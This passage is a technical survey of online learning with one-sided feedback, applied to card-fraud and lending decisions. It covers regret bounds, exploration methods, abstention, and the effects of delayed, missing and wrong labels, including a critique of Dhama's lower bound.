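For a million payments and M₋ = 25, r is √(25/1,000,000) = 0.5%. The bank makes up to 5,000 extra approvals and up to 5,000 undetected wrong declines, so hidden outcomes add at most about 10,000 errors, or 1% of payments. With full feedback, the learner would make at most 25 wrong declines. With a hundred times as many payments, the limit on extra errors grows only tenfold, to about 100,000, or 0.1% of payments.

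The best r changes when errors have different costs. If a wrong approval costs 100 and a wrong decline costs 10, the extra cost is at most 100rT + 10M₋/r. The best r is then about 0.16%, which limits the extra cost to about 316,000. Keeping r at 0.5% would raise that limit to 550,000.

Helmbold and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. Suppose every deterministic learner with full feedback can be forced to make either M₊ wrong approvals or M₋ wrong declines. Then, on some sequence, every learner with one-sided feedback makes at least ½ · min(½√(T·M₋), M₊) errors on average. In the example, if M₊ is at least 2,500, this minimum is 1,250 errors, about an eighth of the 10,000 that the conversion may add.

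### Two mirror-image classes

M₊ and M₋ are specific to one learner, so theorists use the Littlestone dimension to describe the class of rules itself. It is the number of errors an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback. The adversary shows the learner one payment at a time and declares every decision wrong, but at least one rule in the class must agree with all the declared outcomes.

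For example, suppose each rule approves payments up to some limit, and there are 1,024 possible limits. The adversary always picks an amount in the middle of the limits still possible, so each declared error halves that set. After 10 errors only one limit is left, so the dimension is 10. If the limit could be any real number, the adversary could go on forever and the dimension would be infinite.

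The Littlestone dimension does not distinguish errors that the bank sees from errors that it doesn't. Raman and colleagues use two classes to show why this matters. To put them in payment terms, suppose there is no limit to the number of merchant types.

- In the class "decline all but one", each rule approves a single merchant type and declines every other.
- In the class "approve all but one", each rule declines a single merchant type and approves every other.

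Both have a Littlestone dimension of 1. With full feedback, the learner can treat every type alike until its first error, which reveals the exceptional type.

A rule that approves every merchant type but one is as easy to learn with one-sided feedback as with full feedback. The bank approves everything until the first fraud reveals the bad type, and then makes no more errors. A rule that declines every type but one is much harder to learn, because the bank can find the good type only by approving payments, and each wrong approval rules out just one type. Suppose an adversary sends 1,000 payments from each of 1,000 merchant types. Testing every type once leads to up to 1,000 wrong approvals, while never approving the good type leads to 1,000 wrong declines.

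Raman and colleagues describe a simple method for this class. The bank counts how often it has declined each type and tests a type once the count reaches √T. Each test follows √T declines, so the bank runs at most √T tests in T payments, and it wrongly declines the good type at most √T times before testing it. The bank therefore makes at most 1 + 2√T errors, or 2,001 in a million payments. No method can guarantee fewer than √T/8 errors, or 125 in a million payments.

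The effective width, W, measures this difference. It is defined using a tree of the adversary's game, with a payment at each branching point and one branch for each outcome. Each path ends as soon as it contains w honest outcomes. The class "shatters" the tree if, for every path, some rule in the class agrees with all the outcomes along it. The effective width is the smallest w for which the class cannot shatter such trees of unlimited depth.

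W − 1 is the smallest number of wrong declines that a full-feedback learner must allow to keep its wrong approvals below a fixed limit, however long the sequence. For "approve all but one", that number is 0, so W is 1. For "decline all but one", it is 1, so W is 2, because a learner that never risked a wrong decline would have to approve every new merchant type.

Putting M₋ = W − 1 into the conversion gives an upper bound of 2√((W − 1)T) plus a constant. Raman and colleagues prove a lower bound of ⅛√((W − 1)T) for long enough sequences. In the realizable case, the best achievable regret is therefore constant if W is 1, grows as √T if W is larger but finite, and grows as T if W is infinite, which happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

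A regret bound that does not grow with T can still be large. Every class with finitely many rules has W = 1, and the bank can then approve a payment whenever any rule not yet ruled out would approve it. But if there are 50,000 merchant types and each rule declines all but one of them, the bank could make almost 50,000 wrong approvals this way. The counting method makes at most 2,001 errors over a million payments, even though its bound grows with T.

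### Noisy outcomes

In practice no rule classifies every payment correctly, because an honest payment and a fraudulent one can have identical features. Theorists call this the agnostic case, where the learner aims for low regret against the best rule in the class. Helmbold and colleagues left open whether their results extend to this case, and Raman and colleagues showed that they do.

For a finite list of N rules, their method keeps a weight on each rule and proceeds as follows:

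1. It adds up the weights of the rules that would approve the payment, as a share of the total weight.
2. It approves with probability p, which is that share adjusted slightly upwards so that it never falls below a small number η.
3. If it approves, it sees the outcome and reduces the weight of every rule that was wrong, multiplying it by e^(−η/p).
4. If it declines, it leaves all the weights alone.

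Each wrong rule receives a penalty of 1/p, which is inverse-propensity weighting again. An approval also shows which rules would have wrongly declined the transaction, so the method never requires the outcome of a declined transaction. The floor η limits each penalty to at most 1/η.

With η = √(ln N / (2T)), the regret is at most 3√(T ln N). For N = 1,000 rules and T = 1,000,000 payments, η is about 0.19% and the regret is at most about 7,900.

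For infinite classes, Raman and colleagues build a finite list of rules that covers every decision the class could make on the sequence. Regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T), where L is the Littlestone dimension. For the 1,024 spending limits and a million payments, these bounds are about 1,100 and 35,000.

With noisy outcomes, regret grows like √(LT) even for a learner with full feedback, so hiding the outcomes of declined payments multiplies regret by at most a constant times √(ln T). The effect is much greater in the realizable case, where hiding them can raise the number of errors from a fixed number to the order of √T.

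### Learners that don't use randomness

The conversion and the weighting method both approve some payments at random, whereas a fixed threshold is deterministic. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, showed that a deterministic learner can handle every class that is learnable with full feedback. They note that such a learner's error bound holds every time instead of on average, and holds even if the adversary reacts to the learner's decisions.

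In the realizable case, a deterministic learner can do almost as well as a random one. It makes at most about √(LT log T) errors, compared with √(LT) for a random learner, and for some classes no deterministic learner can do better. With noise, the gap can be large. If the best rule makes k errors, a random learner makes about k + √T and a deterministic one about √(kT), leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the class.

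An adversary can predict every decision of a deterministic learner. Suppose ten merchant types arrive one after another, with 100,000 payments each. The class contains one rule that declines every payment and ten rules that each approve a different merchant type and decline the rest. Before the payments start, the adversary works out how many payments of each type the learner would approve if every payment were fraudulent.

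If the learner would approve at least 10,000 payments of every type, the adversary makes every payment fraudulent. The learner then wrongly approves at least 100,000 payments, while the rule that declines everything makes no errors. Otherwise, the learner would approve fewer than 10,000 payments of some type. The adversary makes the declined payments of that type honest and all other payments fraudulent. The learner still sees only fraud among the payments it approves, so it makes the same decisions and wrongly declines more than 90,000 honest payments. The rule that approves only that type makes fewer than 10,000 errors.

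The weighting method's guarantee limits a randomized learner to about 14,600 errors on either sequence. The adversary must fix the sequence before the learner makes its random choices, so it cannot arrange for exactly the declined payments to be honest.

### Choosing which payments to decide first

A bank must answer live card payments in the order they arrive, but a lender with a pile of applications can decide them in any order. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that sees the features of all n cases at the start and chooses the order in which it decides them.

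If the rule is a spending limit that can be any number, an adversary who picks the order of payments can force errors indefinitely. A learner that picks the order can approve payments from smallest to largest and decline the rest after the first fraud, so it makes at most one error.

It does not help with "decline all but one". If the pile contains 1,000 payments from each of 1,000 merchant types, no type looks more promising than the others, so the learner still has to test them.

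Devale and colleagues separate these cases using a number they call the ∅-centered star number. It is the size of the largest set of transactions for which the class contains a rule that declines them all and, for each transaction, a rule that approves only that one. The star number is 1 for spending limits and infinite for "decline all but one". They find that regret in the realizable case can grow in four ways: it stays constant, keeps growing but no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows as n. The √n rate applies when the star number is infinite but the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of transactions that the rules in the class can divide into approvals and declines in every possible way. It is 1 for spending limits, even where the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

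The learner for the √n case repeats two steps. It drops every rule that would approve only a few of the remaining cases, then approves the case that the largest share of the surviving rules would approve. If that case turns out bad, it discards all the rules that would have approved it. Dropping the strictest rules is safe because, if one of them is correct, few good cases remain and declining the rest causes few errors. For 10,000 cases and a VC dimension of 1, the learner makes at most about 608 errors. With noisy outcomes, regret grows like √n times the square root of the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

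### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Approving a random sample of the payments that the rule would decline wastes approvals, because it is as likely to pick a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent as one that is uncertain. Sculley tested the idea on spam filtering in 2007 and, according to Jiang and colleagues, found it less effective than a simple greedy strategy. A statistical model makes it possible to choose more selectively which payments to approve.

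Jiang and colleagues use the regression model from their greedy failure theorem, in which the learner should accept a case with features x if its expected value, μ(x·β*), exceeds a cut-off c. Their own rule works like this:

1. Accept a small starting batch whose features vary in every direction. Compute the matrix A, the sum of xxᵀ over the accepted cases.
2. Fit the weights β to the outcomes of all the cases accepted so far.
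3. For a new case, compute the estimated value μ(x·β) and the uncertainty √(xᵀA⁻¹x).
4. Accept the case if the estimate plus ρ times the uncertainty exceeds c, where ρ sets how generous the rule is.
5. If it accepts, record the outcome and add xxᵀ to A, which lowers the uncertainty of similar cases.

If the only feature is the group a case belongs to, the uncertainty is 1/√n, where n is the number of accepted cases from that group. For payments, the optimistic rule subtracts a bonus from the estimated fraud rate. The outcome of one payment has a standard deviation of about 0.3 near the 9.1% cut-off, so a bonus of two standard errors is 0.6/√n. After 2 frauds in 20 payments, the estimate is 10% and the bonus is 13 percentage points. A greedy rule would stop approving the group, but the optimistic rule continues. It stops after about 4,400 payments if the observed rate stays at 10%, or after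 about 100 if the observed rate is 15%.

When cases share features, the bonus is small for any combination of features that the accepted cases already cover. A payment to a new type of merchant therefore gets a large bonus, while an otherwise ordinary payment for an unusual amount gets a modest one.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, when cases arrive one at a time, the total loss of their optimistic rule grows like d√T for T cases with d features, ignoring logarithms and constants. Their simpler method accepts everything at first and then fixes its rule, and its loss grows like dT^(2/3). To bring the average loss per case down to ε, the optimistic rule needs about 1/ε² cases and the fixed one about 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 against 1,000,000, if the constants are equal. The optimistic rule's guarantee also holds however the features arrive, whereas the fixed rule's holds only if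 every case comes from the same population.

The bound has a large constant for fraud because it contains the ratio of the steepest slope of μ to its shallowest. For logistic regression the steepest slope is 0.25, and where the fraud probability is 0.1% the slope is about 0.001, so the ratio is at least 250. Most payments have an even lower fraud probability, so the theorem gives little information about the size of regret on real payment data, although the growth rate still holds.

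In their experiments on ten public datasets, they trained the initial model on 5% of the cases. Besides the greedy rule, they tried accepting would-be rejections at random, in the spirit of Helmbold and colleagues, and a flat bonus that was the same for every case and shrank like 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. These are total losses for linear regression with the cut-off at the median:

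| Dataset | Greedy | Random extra acceptances | Flat bonus | Uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 239 | 212 | 162 | 145 |
| Bank marketing | 164 | 118 | 86 | 75 |
| German credit | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Customer churn | 47 | 31 | 19 | 15 |
| Eye state from brain signals | 256 | 176 | 97 | 120 |

The flat bonus achieved most of the improvement over the greedy rule, and random acceptance achieved much less. Across two cut-offs and two model types, the uncertainty bonus had the lowest loss in 33 of 40 comparisons. Most of the exceptions were with logistic regression at the higher cut-off, where the differences between methods were often small.

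Jiang and colleagues tuned every method except the greedy one on each dataset, so the tuning gives their method an advantage only over the greedy rule. They measured loss against the same type of model fitted to the complete dataset. This comparison can't show the harm from using a model of the wrong shape, because it treats the best model of that shape as the truth.

### Bayesian and neural versions

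An older way to allow for uncertainty is to draw parameter values at random from those that are plausible given the data. Thompson proposed this in 1933 for comparing medical treatments, and Chapelle and Li tested it in 2011 with Bayesian logistic regression on online advertising. To use this method, the bank keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights. For each payment, it draws one set of weights, computes the fraud probability they imply, and approves the payment if that probability is below the cut-off.

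In the earlier example of a group with 2 frauds in 20 payments, a bank that initially considered every fraud rate equally likely would assign a probability of about 30% to a rate below 1/11. It would therefore approve about 30% of the group's later payments. If the true rate is 5%, the results of those payments gradually lead the bank to resume approving the group's payments regularly, but if it is 15%, the probability of a rate below 1/11 soon falls close to zero.

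Neural networks make both approaches harder, because they have no simple equivalent of the matrix A. The method in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by adding each new applicant to the training data with a made-up label of "repaid" and retraining the network. It grants the loan if the retrained network predicts repayment. The made-up label changes the prediction when there are few similar cases on record, but has little effect when many similar applicants have defaulted.

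The same thing happens with simple counts. Suppose the made-up label counts as 10 honest payments. For a group with 2 frauds in 20 payments, the fraud rate falls from 10% to 2/30, or 6.7%, and the bank approves. For a group with 200 frauds in 2,000 payments, it falls only to 200/2,010, or just under 10%, and the bank declines.

On three benchmark problems, the method matched or beat the greedy rule, a rule with random exploration, and NeuralUCB, which adds a bonus to a network's predictions. The method was three to five times as likely to overturn the network's rejection when the applicant was good as when the applicant was bad. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically if default follows a smooth logistic model and the data meet a separability condition.

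Later theory, such as the work of Balagopalan and colleagues on partial monitoring, covers general classes of functions instead of particular models.

### Abstaining and then seeing nothing

Several papers from 2026 study a learner that can predict "good", predict "bad" or abstain, and that sees the outcome only if it makes a prediction. Ordinary cases come from a fixed population that the learner doesn't know, and an adversary can insert any number of other cases among them. Errors count against the learner on every case, but abstentions count only on ordinary cases.

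This setting resembles that of a bank whose normal customers share their payment system with thieves. The main difference is that a prediction of "bad" also reveals the outcome, as if the bank phoned the cardholder about every payment it judged fraudulent. The guarantees therefore do not apply when a bank declines a payment without learning the outcome, but how these learners handle missing outcomes is still relevant.

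In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), errors and wrongful abstentions both grow like T^(3/4) when the learner balances them. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to √(dT), where d is the VC dimension, and proves that no learner can do better. The guarantee holds whether or not the learner sees the outcome after abstaining.

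They point out that training on every observed outcome would be a mistake, because the learner's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Their learner instead keeps the features of every case, which are visible even when it abstains, and uses outcomes only after errors, to rule out candidate rules.

For example, suppose a learner's past errors have narrowed a spending limit to between 500 and 900 dollars. The learner measures the remaining ambiguity as 1 + βm, where m is the number of past payments in that range and β is a small constant (the full version also gives older payments more weight). When a payment of 700 dollars arrives, the learner computes how much ambiguity would remain after each possible outcome. If both amounts exceed three quarters of the current ambiguity, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the outcome that would leave more ambiguity, so an error leaves at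 most three quarters of the current ambiguity.

With a million payments, β is √(1/1,000,000) = 0.001. If the past payments in the range are split evenly around 700, the learner abstains until the range contains 1,000 past payments. Ordinary customers rarely make payments in a range with so few past payments, so abstaining there affects few of them. In a busier range, an error is worth risking because it shows the learner how to handle many other payments. The proof limits errors to about 13,900 in this example.

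These results assume that one rule in the class is right about every case. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) drops that assumption and compares the learner's errors with those of the best rule on the cases where the learner made a prediction. For a parameter α between 0 and 1, the excess errors are at most 4√(T^(1+α) log N), where N measures the richness of the class, and the wrongful abstentions are at most 3T^(1−α) plus a term that grows only with a power of log T. At α = 1/3, both limits grow as T^(2/3). With that α, a million payments and N = 1,000, the limit on excess errors is about 105,000, so the bound is useful only over much longer horizons.

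### What the guarantees assume

| Method | How cases arrive | What must hold for outcomes | Growth of errors or regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra approvals (Helmbold and colleagues) | Any order, fixed in advance | One rule is always right | √T |
| Weighted rules (Raman and colleagues) | Any order, fixed in advance | Nothing | √T, or √(T log T) for infinite classes |
| Accept everything, then fix the rule (Jiang and colleagues) | One fixed population | The model is correct | T^(2/3) |
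| Uncertainty bonus (Jiang and colleagues) | Any order | The model is correct | √T |
| Made-up labels (Pacchiano and colleagues) | Any order | Smooth logistic model, separable data | log T |
| Abstention (Blanchard and colleagues) | Fixed population plus inserted cases | One rule is always right | √T |

The table leaves out logarithms in the rows for Jiang and colleagues.

The uncertainty bonus can fail when the model has the wrong shape, because it accounts only for uncertainty about the weights. The straight line described earlier predicts 15% fraud at 3,000 dollars, when the true rate levels off at 5%. After 100,000 payments below 1,000 dollars, the bank has a very precise estimate of the line's slope, so the bonus for a payment of 3,000 dollars is tiny. The bank declines the payment and never tests the prediction.

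The weighting method does not depend on a correct model, but its benchmark can be weak. If every rule in the class uses a straight line, low regret only means doing about as well as the best straight line. The benchmark can also be weak when the population changes. If thieves move from one merchant type to another, no fixed rule does well, and a bank can have low regret while losing a lot of money. Pacchiano and colleagues allow the mix of applicants to change, for example when a lender that has seen only small loan requests starts to get large ones, but they assume that the chance of repayment for an applicant with given features stays the same.

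Each guarantee also needs a limit on the loss from a single decision. If every error counts as 1, the limit is 1. If losses depend on the payment amount, the regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. A bank that handles payments of up to 50,000 dollars therefore gets a bound 1,000 times as large as a bank that handles payments of up to 50 dollars, even if large payments are rare.

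All the methods in the table also assume that the correct outcome of an approved case is available as soon as the decision is made. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that in lending the outcome often arrives much later.

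## Late, missing and wrong labels in card payments

A bank doesn't learn the outcome of an approved payment straight away. The label can take weeks to arrive, it can be wrong, and sometimes it never comes. Approving more payments does not prevent these problems, which add to the missing outcomes of declined payments.

### From 10,000 frauds to 2,300 labels

Dhama illustrates the losses with an invented month in which a network handles a million payments, 10,000 of them fraudulent:

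| What happens | Frauds lost | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| The bank declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report has not arrived when the model is trained | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The label is wrong | about 200 | about 2,300 |

Policy-induced censorship accounts for only the 4,000 declined frauds. The other missing, late and wrong labels are for payments that the bank approved. Some frauds go unreported because the amount is small, the cardholder doesn't notice, or the issuing bank absorbs the loss without filing a report. Reports arrive late when a dispute crosses borders or a bank works slowly. A label is wrong if, for example, the bank settles a stolen-card fraud as a merchant's mistake.

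The network would record a fraud rate of about 0.24% instead of 1%. Legitimate payments mislabeled as fraud would raise the recorded rate, as when a cardholder forgets a purchase and disputes it.

The share of frauds that produce a label varies with the type of fraud. For stolen cards, Dhama supposes that the bank approves 60% of the fraudulent payments, that victims report 75% of those, and that 85% of the reports arrive in time, so 38% of the frauds produce a label. Some criminals invent a person, build up that person's credit record over months, then borrow as much as they can and vanish. During the build-up nobody has anything to report, so the share is zero. When cardholders falsely dispute their own purchases, the bank has approved nearly all of the payments because they look normal.

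### Late reports and default labels

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports delays measured in a working fraud-detection system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, and some cardholders reported frauds weeks later. These figures cover only frauds that were eventually found, so they can't show how many went undetected.

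While a label is missing, the records usually treat the payment as honest. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes this in Microsoft's online sales. The database marks every new payment as not fraudulent and changes the mark only if a chargeback (a refund that the cardholder's bank forces after a dispute) arrives. Recent payments therefore look safer than they are. In the example above, 1,500 of the 4,000 frauds that will eventually be reported have not been reported yet, so the month's reported fraud would be 37.5% below its final total.

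A fraud team can wait until the labels are complete and miss the newest kinds of fraud, or use recent data and underestimate fraud. Li and colleagues also found that banks and manual reviewers reject fewer payments when recently reported fraud falls. Delays in reporting could therefore lead them to approve more payments.

Waiting does not help with fraud that nobody ever reports. Suppose 30% of frauds go unreported and are recorded as honest payments. A group with a true fraud rate of 12% then has a recorded rate of 8.4%, which is below the 9.1% cut-off, so the bank approves its payments. Each approved payment costs 12 on average, compared with 8.80 for declining it. The bank would approve any group with a true rate of up to 13%, however much data it collected. If it knew that 30% of frauds go unreported, it could lower the cut-off for recorded rates to 6.4%, but it can't work out that share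 from fraud reports alone.

### Dhama's lower bound

Dhama combines these losses in a theorem about the least regret that any learner can guarantee:

R_T ≥ c · √( (KT + D) · log N / [(1 − γ)(1 − δ)(1 − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁)²] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- R_T is the best learner's regret over T payments in the worst environment, with the loss on each payment scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K is the number of actions, which is three.
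- D is the total delay. Each label that eventually arrives adds the number of rounds, or payments, that pass before it does.
- N measures the richness of the class of rules, such as the number of rules in it.
- γ is the average probability that the issuing bank never reports a payment's label.
- δ is the average share of payments that the learner declines.
- ε₁₀ is the probability that a fraud gets the label "honest", and ε₀₁ the probability that an honest payment gets the label "fraud". Their sum must be below 1.
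- c is a positive constant that the theorem does not specify.

The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine N environments so similar that they are hard to tell apart. In each one, a different rule is best by a small margin Δ. A learner that can't tell which environment it is in often follows the wrong rule and loses about Δ per payment.
2. If every label arrived at once and were correct, identifying the environment would take about (log N)/Δ² payments. A margin of about √(log N / T) can therefore stay hidden for all T payments, which costs about √(T log N). For delayed labels, Dhama takes a result from earlier work that puts KT + D in place of T.
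3. A label that nobody sees carries no information. If only a share (1 − γ)(1 − δ) of the labels gets through, the learner has that much less information.
4. Wrong labels make the environments look more alike. If two true fraud rates differ by Δ, the recorded rates differ by only (1 − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁)Δ. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so this factor enters the formula squared.

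Suppose that 30% of labels go unreported, the bank declines 5% of payments, and the two error rates add up to 10%. The denominator is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9² = 0.539, and 1/√0.539 is 1.36, so the minimum regret is 36% higher than with perfect labels. Unreported labels alone would raise it by 20%, label errors alone by 11%, and declines alone by less than 3%.

Dhama concludes that better reporting can reduce the minimum regret more than equal-sized improvements in model complexity. The formula cannot support this comparison, because log N is in the numerator, so a richer class of rules raises the minimum regret. Going from a thousand rules to a million doubles log N and raises the minimum by 41%. The theorem covers only the regret, but a bank's total loss also includes the loss of the best rule in the class, which may be much lower with a million rules than with a thousand.

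### Labels lost at a fixed rate

When labels disappear at a rate that the learner can't change, the formula agrees with established results. In label-efficient prediction, which Helmbold and Panizza introduced in 1997, a learner must decide in all T rounds but can ask for the outcome in at most m of them. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, established upper and lower bounds that match, and Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, gave a simpler proof of the lower one. For N rules, regret grows like T√(log N / m). If the learner sees a share q of all labels, then m = qT and

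T · √(log N / (qT)) = √(T log N / q).

Seeing a share q of the labels therefore multiplies regret by 1/√q, or 1.20 when q is 70%, the same factor as in Dhama's formula.

A result in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) also supports the squared factor for wrong labels. The paper studies a learner that sees the losses of all actions, each flipped with the same probability. If the error rates in the two directions add up to 1 − ε, the best possible regret is proportional to 1/ε. An error rate of 5% in each direction gives ε = 0.9 and raises regret by 11%, as in the formula.

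The two kinds of error do not matter equally when fraud is rare, however. The information that one label gives about the true fraud rate is

(1 − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁)² / (r(1 − r)),

where r is the recorded fraud rate. Near the 9.1% cut-off, labelling 10% of frauds as honest reduces this information by 11%, which raises regret by about 6%. Labelling 10% of honest payments as fraud reduces it by 55% and raises regret by about 49%, because false reports are then as common as true ones. The formula gives 11% in both cases.

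Missing labels increase regret by a smaller percentage when the bank can also use a challenge that reveals nothing. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) extends the feedback graphs described earlier to feedback that arrives only with probability q. Ignoring logarithms, regret over T payments grows like √(T/q) if the bank can only approve or decline, and like T^(2/3)/q^(1/3) if it can also use the challenge. Losing 30% of the labels therefore increases regret by 20% without the challenge and 13% with it.

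The 1/√q factor is also too pessimistic for a learner that can choose which labels to collect. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 rules, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that such a learner had only slightly more regret than one that saw every label, while collecting far fewer of them. Getting the answer before deciding helps even more, and a bank might do this by phoning the cardholder. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a learner with T rounds and N rules that can ask for the best action in k rounds and gets feedback only in those rounds. Its regret is at most 2T√(2 log N / k) or 2T² log N / k², whichever is smaller. For a million payments, 1,000 rules and 100,000 phone calls, these limits are about 23,500 and 1,400, so the second applies.

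### The decline rate is the learner's own choice

The learner can't change how many frauds go unreported, but it chooses how many payments to decline. A rule that declines everything has δ = 1, so the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. But no loss is above 1, so regret can't exceed T. Resler and Mansour cap their lower bound at T, and the same cap would remove this contradiction.

It would not solve the main problem, that the right-hand side of the formula changes with the learner it is supposed to constrain. A learner can see more outcomes by approving more payments, and the formula ignores the regret this adds. As explained earlier, the added regret is small where the decision is hard, so when the bank can only approve or decline, hiding the outcomes of declined payments multiplies regret by at most a constant and logarithmic factors.

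The factor 1 − δ would make sense for declines that someone else imposes at random. Li and colleagues describe a similar case at Microsoft, which sends the payments it has approved to the issuing bank. The bank may still refuse them, though not at random, and Microsoft can't recover those outcomes by changing its own rule.

Dhama also gives a version of the bound in which every rate can depend on the features of the payment and on the issuing bank. It replaces the single denominator with the average of 1/q, where q is the chance of a usable label for each kind of payment. The two versions disagree when the rule always declines some kind of payment. Take the earlier million payments, of which the bank always declines 20,000, and suppose that all other labels are perfect:

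| Treatment of the 20,000 risky payments | Increase using the average decline rate | Increase using the average of 1/q |
|---|---|---|
| Approve none | 1% | Infinite |
| Approve one in 1,000 at random | 1% | 358% |

Neither version gives the right answer for a bank that approves none of the 20,000 payments. If all of them were honest, declining them would cost 200,000. The true loss is therefore finite, but it grows in proportion to T, the number of payments, rather than to √T.

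The factor K also needs a better justification, because it comes from problems with bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. In Audibert and Bubeck's summary of known bounds, the number of actions multiplies regret by about √K under bandit feedback, but enters only through a logarithm when the learner sees every loss, as a bank does after an approval. With K = 3, the factor is at most √3, or about 1.73, and the unspecified constant c can absorb it. But this increase of up to 73% is still larger than the 36% that the three kinds of lost information add together.

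A sound lower bound would include only the losses that the learner can't influence, such as unreported frauds and wrong labels. It would let the learner approve any payment, penalize each wrong approval, and never exceed T. It would also need an explicit assumption about whether a challenge reveals anything, because that determines whether the bound grows as √T or T^(2/3).

The bound would also need to state whether the learner knows the reporting and error rates, because this can change how fast regret grows. In one of Resler and Mansour's models, label quality varies at random from round to round, from perfect to uninformative. Regret grows like T^(2/3) if the learner knows the quality in each round, and like T if it doesn't.

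### What delay costs

The delay term in the formula has solid support. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, prove that with N rules and K actions the best possible regret is of order √(KT log N) + √(D log N). For the second term, they divide the rounds into blocks of d + 1. All the feedback from a block arrives when it ends, and the losses stay the same throughout the block. The learner therefore gets only T/(d + 1) separate lessons, and a mistake in any of them costs up to d + 1. Its regret is at least of order

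(d + 1) · √(T log N / (d + 1)) = √((d + 1) T log N).

This holds even if the learner eventually sees every loss.

Payment labels arrive slowly enough to make the delay term very large. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments a day and every label takes ten days, so each label arrives 100,000 payments late. Over a year, the number of payments T is 3.65 million and the total delay D is 365 billion. With 1,000 rules, and ignoring constants, √(T log N) is about 5,000 and √(D log N) is about 1.6 million. In the worst case, the bank gets only about 36 separate rounds of feedback a year.

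With delays this long, missing labels hardly matter in the worst case. If 30% of the labels in a block of 100,000 payments disappear, the other 70,000 still show clearly which rule was best in that block. Dhama's formula nevertheless divides D by 1 − γ, which raises the minimum by 20%. In the result of Levy and colleagues, the number of actions multiplies T but not D, because seeing fewer losses makes each estimate noisier without making it any later. The same reasoning for labels lost at a fixed rate gives regret of order

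√( (T/q + D) · log N ),

where q is the share of labels seen. For the bank above, losing 30% of the labels changes this by less than 0.001%.

The worst case assumes that the best rule can keep changing. Delay costs far less if fraud rates stay the same. In the earlier group with a 15% fraud rate, the bank stops after 770 approvals, at a total extra cost of 5,000. If the group makes 500 payments a day and labels take ten days, the bank approves another 5,000 payments while it waits for those labels. Each costs 6.50 more than declining, so the delay adds a one-time cost of 32,500, however long the bank operates.

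*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that nearly achieves the best possible regret whether losses are stable or changing. It begins by assuming that losses are stable and stops using actions that look inferior, except for occasional trials. If those trials or other checks contradict the assumption, it switches to a method designed for changing losses. This matters for payments because a bank can't tell in advance whether thieves will change tactics.

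The total delay D can also overstate the difficulty. A few very late labels can make it huge, but a learner can simply ignore them. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, replace √D with the smallest possible value of

(number of rounds ignored) + √(total delay of the other rounds).

Suppose that 1,000 of a million labels arrive 500,000 payments late and the rest arrive 100 payments late. The total delay is about 600 million, and its square root is about 24,500. Ignoring the 1,000 latest labels reduces the delay term to about 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000. Ryabchenko and colleagues also stop counting delay at the last round, because a label that arrives after that can't affect any decision. Dhama's D includes every finite delay in full, so one extremely late label could push the bound above T.

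| Result | Setting | What delay adds to regret, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | N rules, losses can change arbitrarily | √(D log N) |
| Levy and colleagues | N possible models of the losses, labels arrive in order | √(longest delay × D × log N) |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Losses can change arbitrarily | √D |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Stable losses | Most labels outstanding at once × average gap between actions |
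| Ryabchenko and colleagues | Convex losses that can change arbitrarily | Rounds ignored + √(delay of the others) |

The second row applies when the learner fits a model of the losses instead of comparing rules directly. Levy and colleagues prove that a delay of a single round can then make regret grow in proportion to T, unless the fitted model changes only gradually as data arrive. Their guarantee also assumes that labels arrive in the order of the decisions. Payment labels arrive out of order because a domestic dispute can finish long before a cross-border one that began earlier.

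### Differences between issuing banks

Some banks report fraud promptly and others rarely do. Dhama allows for this by averaging 1/[(1 − γ)(1 − δ)(1 − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁)²] over banks, weighted by their number of payments. This average is at least as high as the value for a uniform network with the same average rates.

For example, suppose two banks handle equal numbers of payments and report 90% and 50% of their labels. On average they report 70%, and 1/0.7 is 1.43. But the average of 1/0.9 and 1/0.5 is 1.56, so the minimum regret is about 4% higher than if both reported 70%. This reasoning is sound when the learner can't change the reporting rates. An adversary can make the rules differ by more at the bank with fewer labels without revealing the difference.

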